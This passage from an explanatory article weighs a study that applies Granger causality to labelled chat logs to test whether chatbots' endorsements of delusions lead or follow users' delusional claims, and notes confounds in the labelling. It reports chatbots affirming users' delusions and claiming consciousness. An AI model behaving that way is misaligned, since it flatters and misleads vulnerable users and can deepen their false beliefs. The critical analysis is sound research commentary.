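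The researchers also removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, and the predictions became significantly worse. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict what the user will say next, beyond what the user's own history shows. Economists call this Granger causality, after Clive Granger, who proposed it in 1969, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the change. If a user becomes agitated one evening, for example, that may show first in the topics she raises, then in the chatbot's answers and then in her own claims, and the chatbot will appear to have led her.

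The labelling may also have created some of the link. The language model saw the three previous messages when it labelled each one, so a reply such as "yes, exactly" would count as endorsing a delusion if the chatbot had just stated one. That would link the chatbot's message to the user's next message and fade within a turn or two, much like the effect in the table. Labelling the messages without that context would show how much of the effect remains.

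This study adds the order of events, which is relevant to drift and missing from the larger studies. It doesn't record the content of the belief, though. If the chatbot claims to be conscious and the user replies that she can travel faster than light, both messages count as endorsements, and under the model the first may have influenced the second. The study also doesn't cover the chatbot's corrections, so it can't show whether a user who hears a firm "no" moves back toward ordinary beliefs.

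The model needs only the order of the messages and a yes-or-no label for each one, so an analyst could fit it without seeing any text. Mehta and colleagues suggest that companies could produce the labels with a system such as Clio. If the labels recorded a stance on one proposition instead of delusions, the same equations could estimate how far chatbots lead their users' opinions and how far chatbots follow them. It would be difficult to find people who return to one proposition often enough. These 19 participants averaged more than 20,000 messages each with their chatbots, whereas most WildChat conversations are very short.
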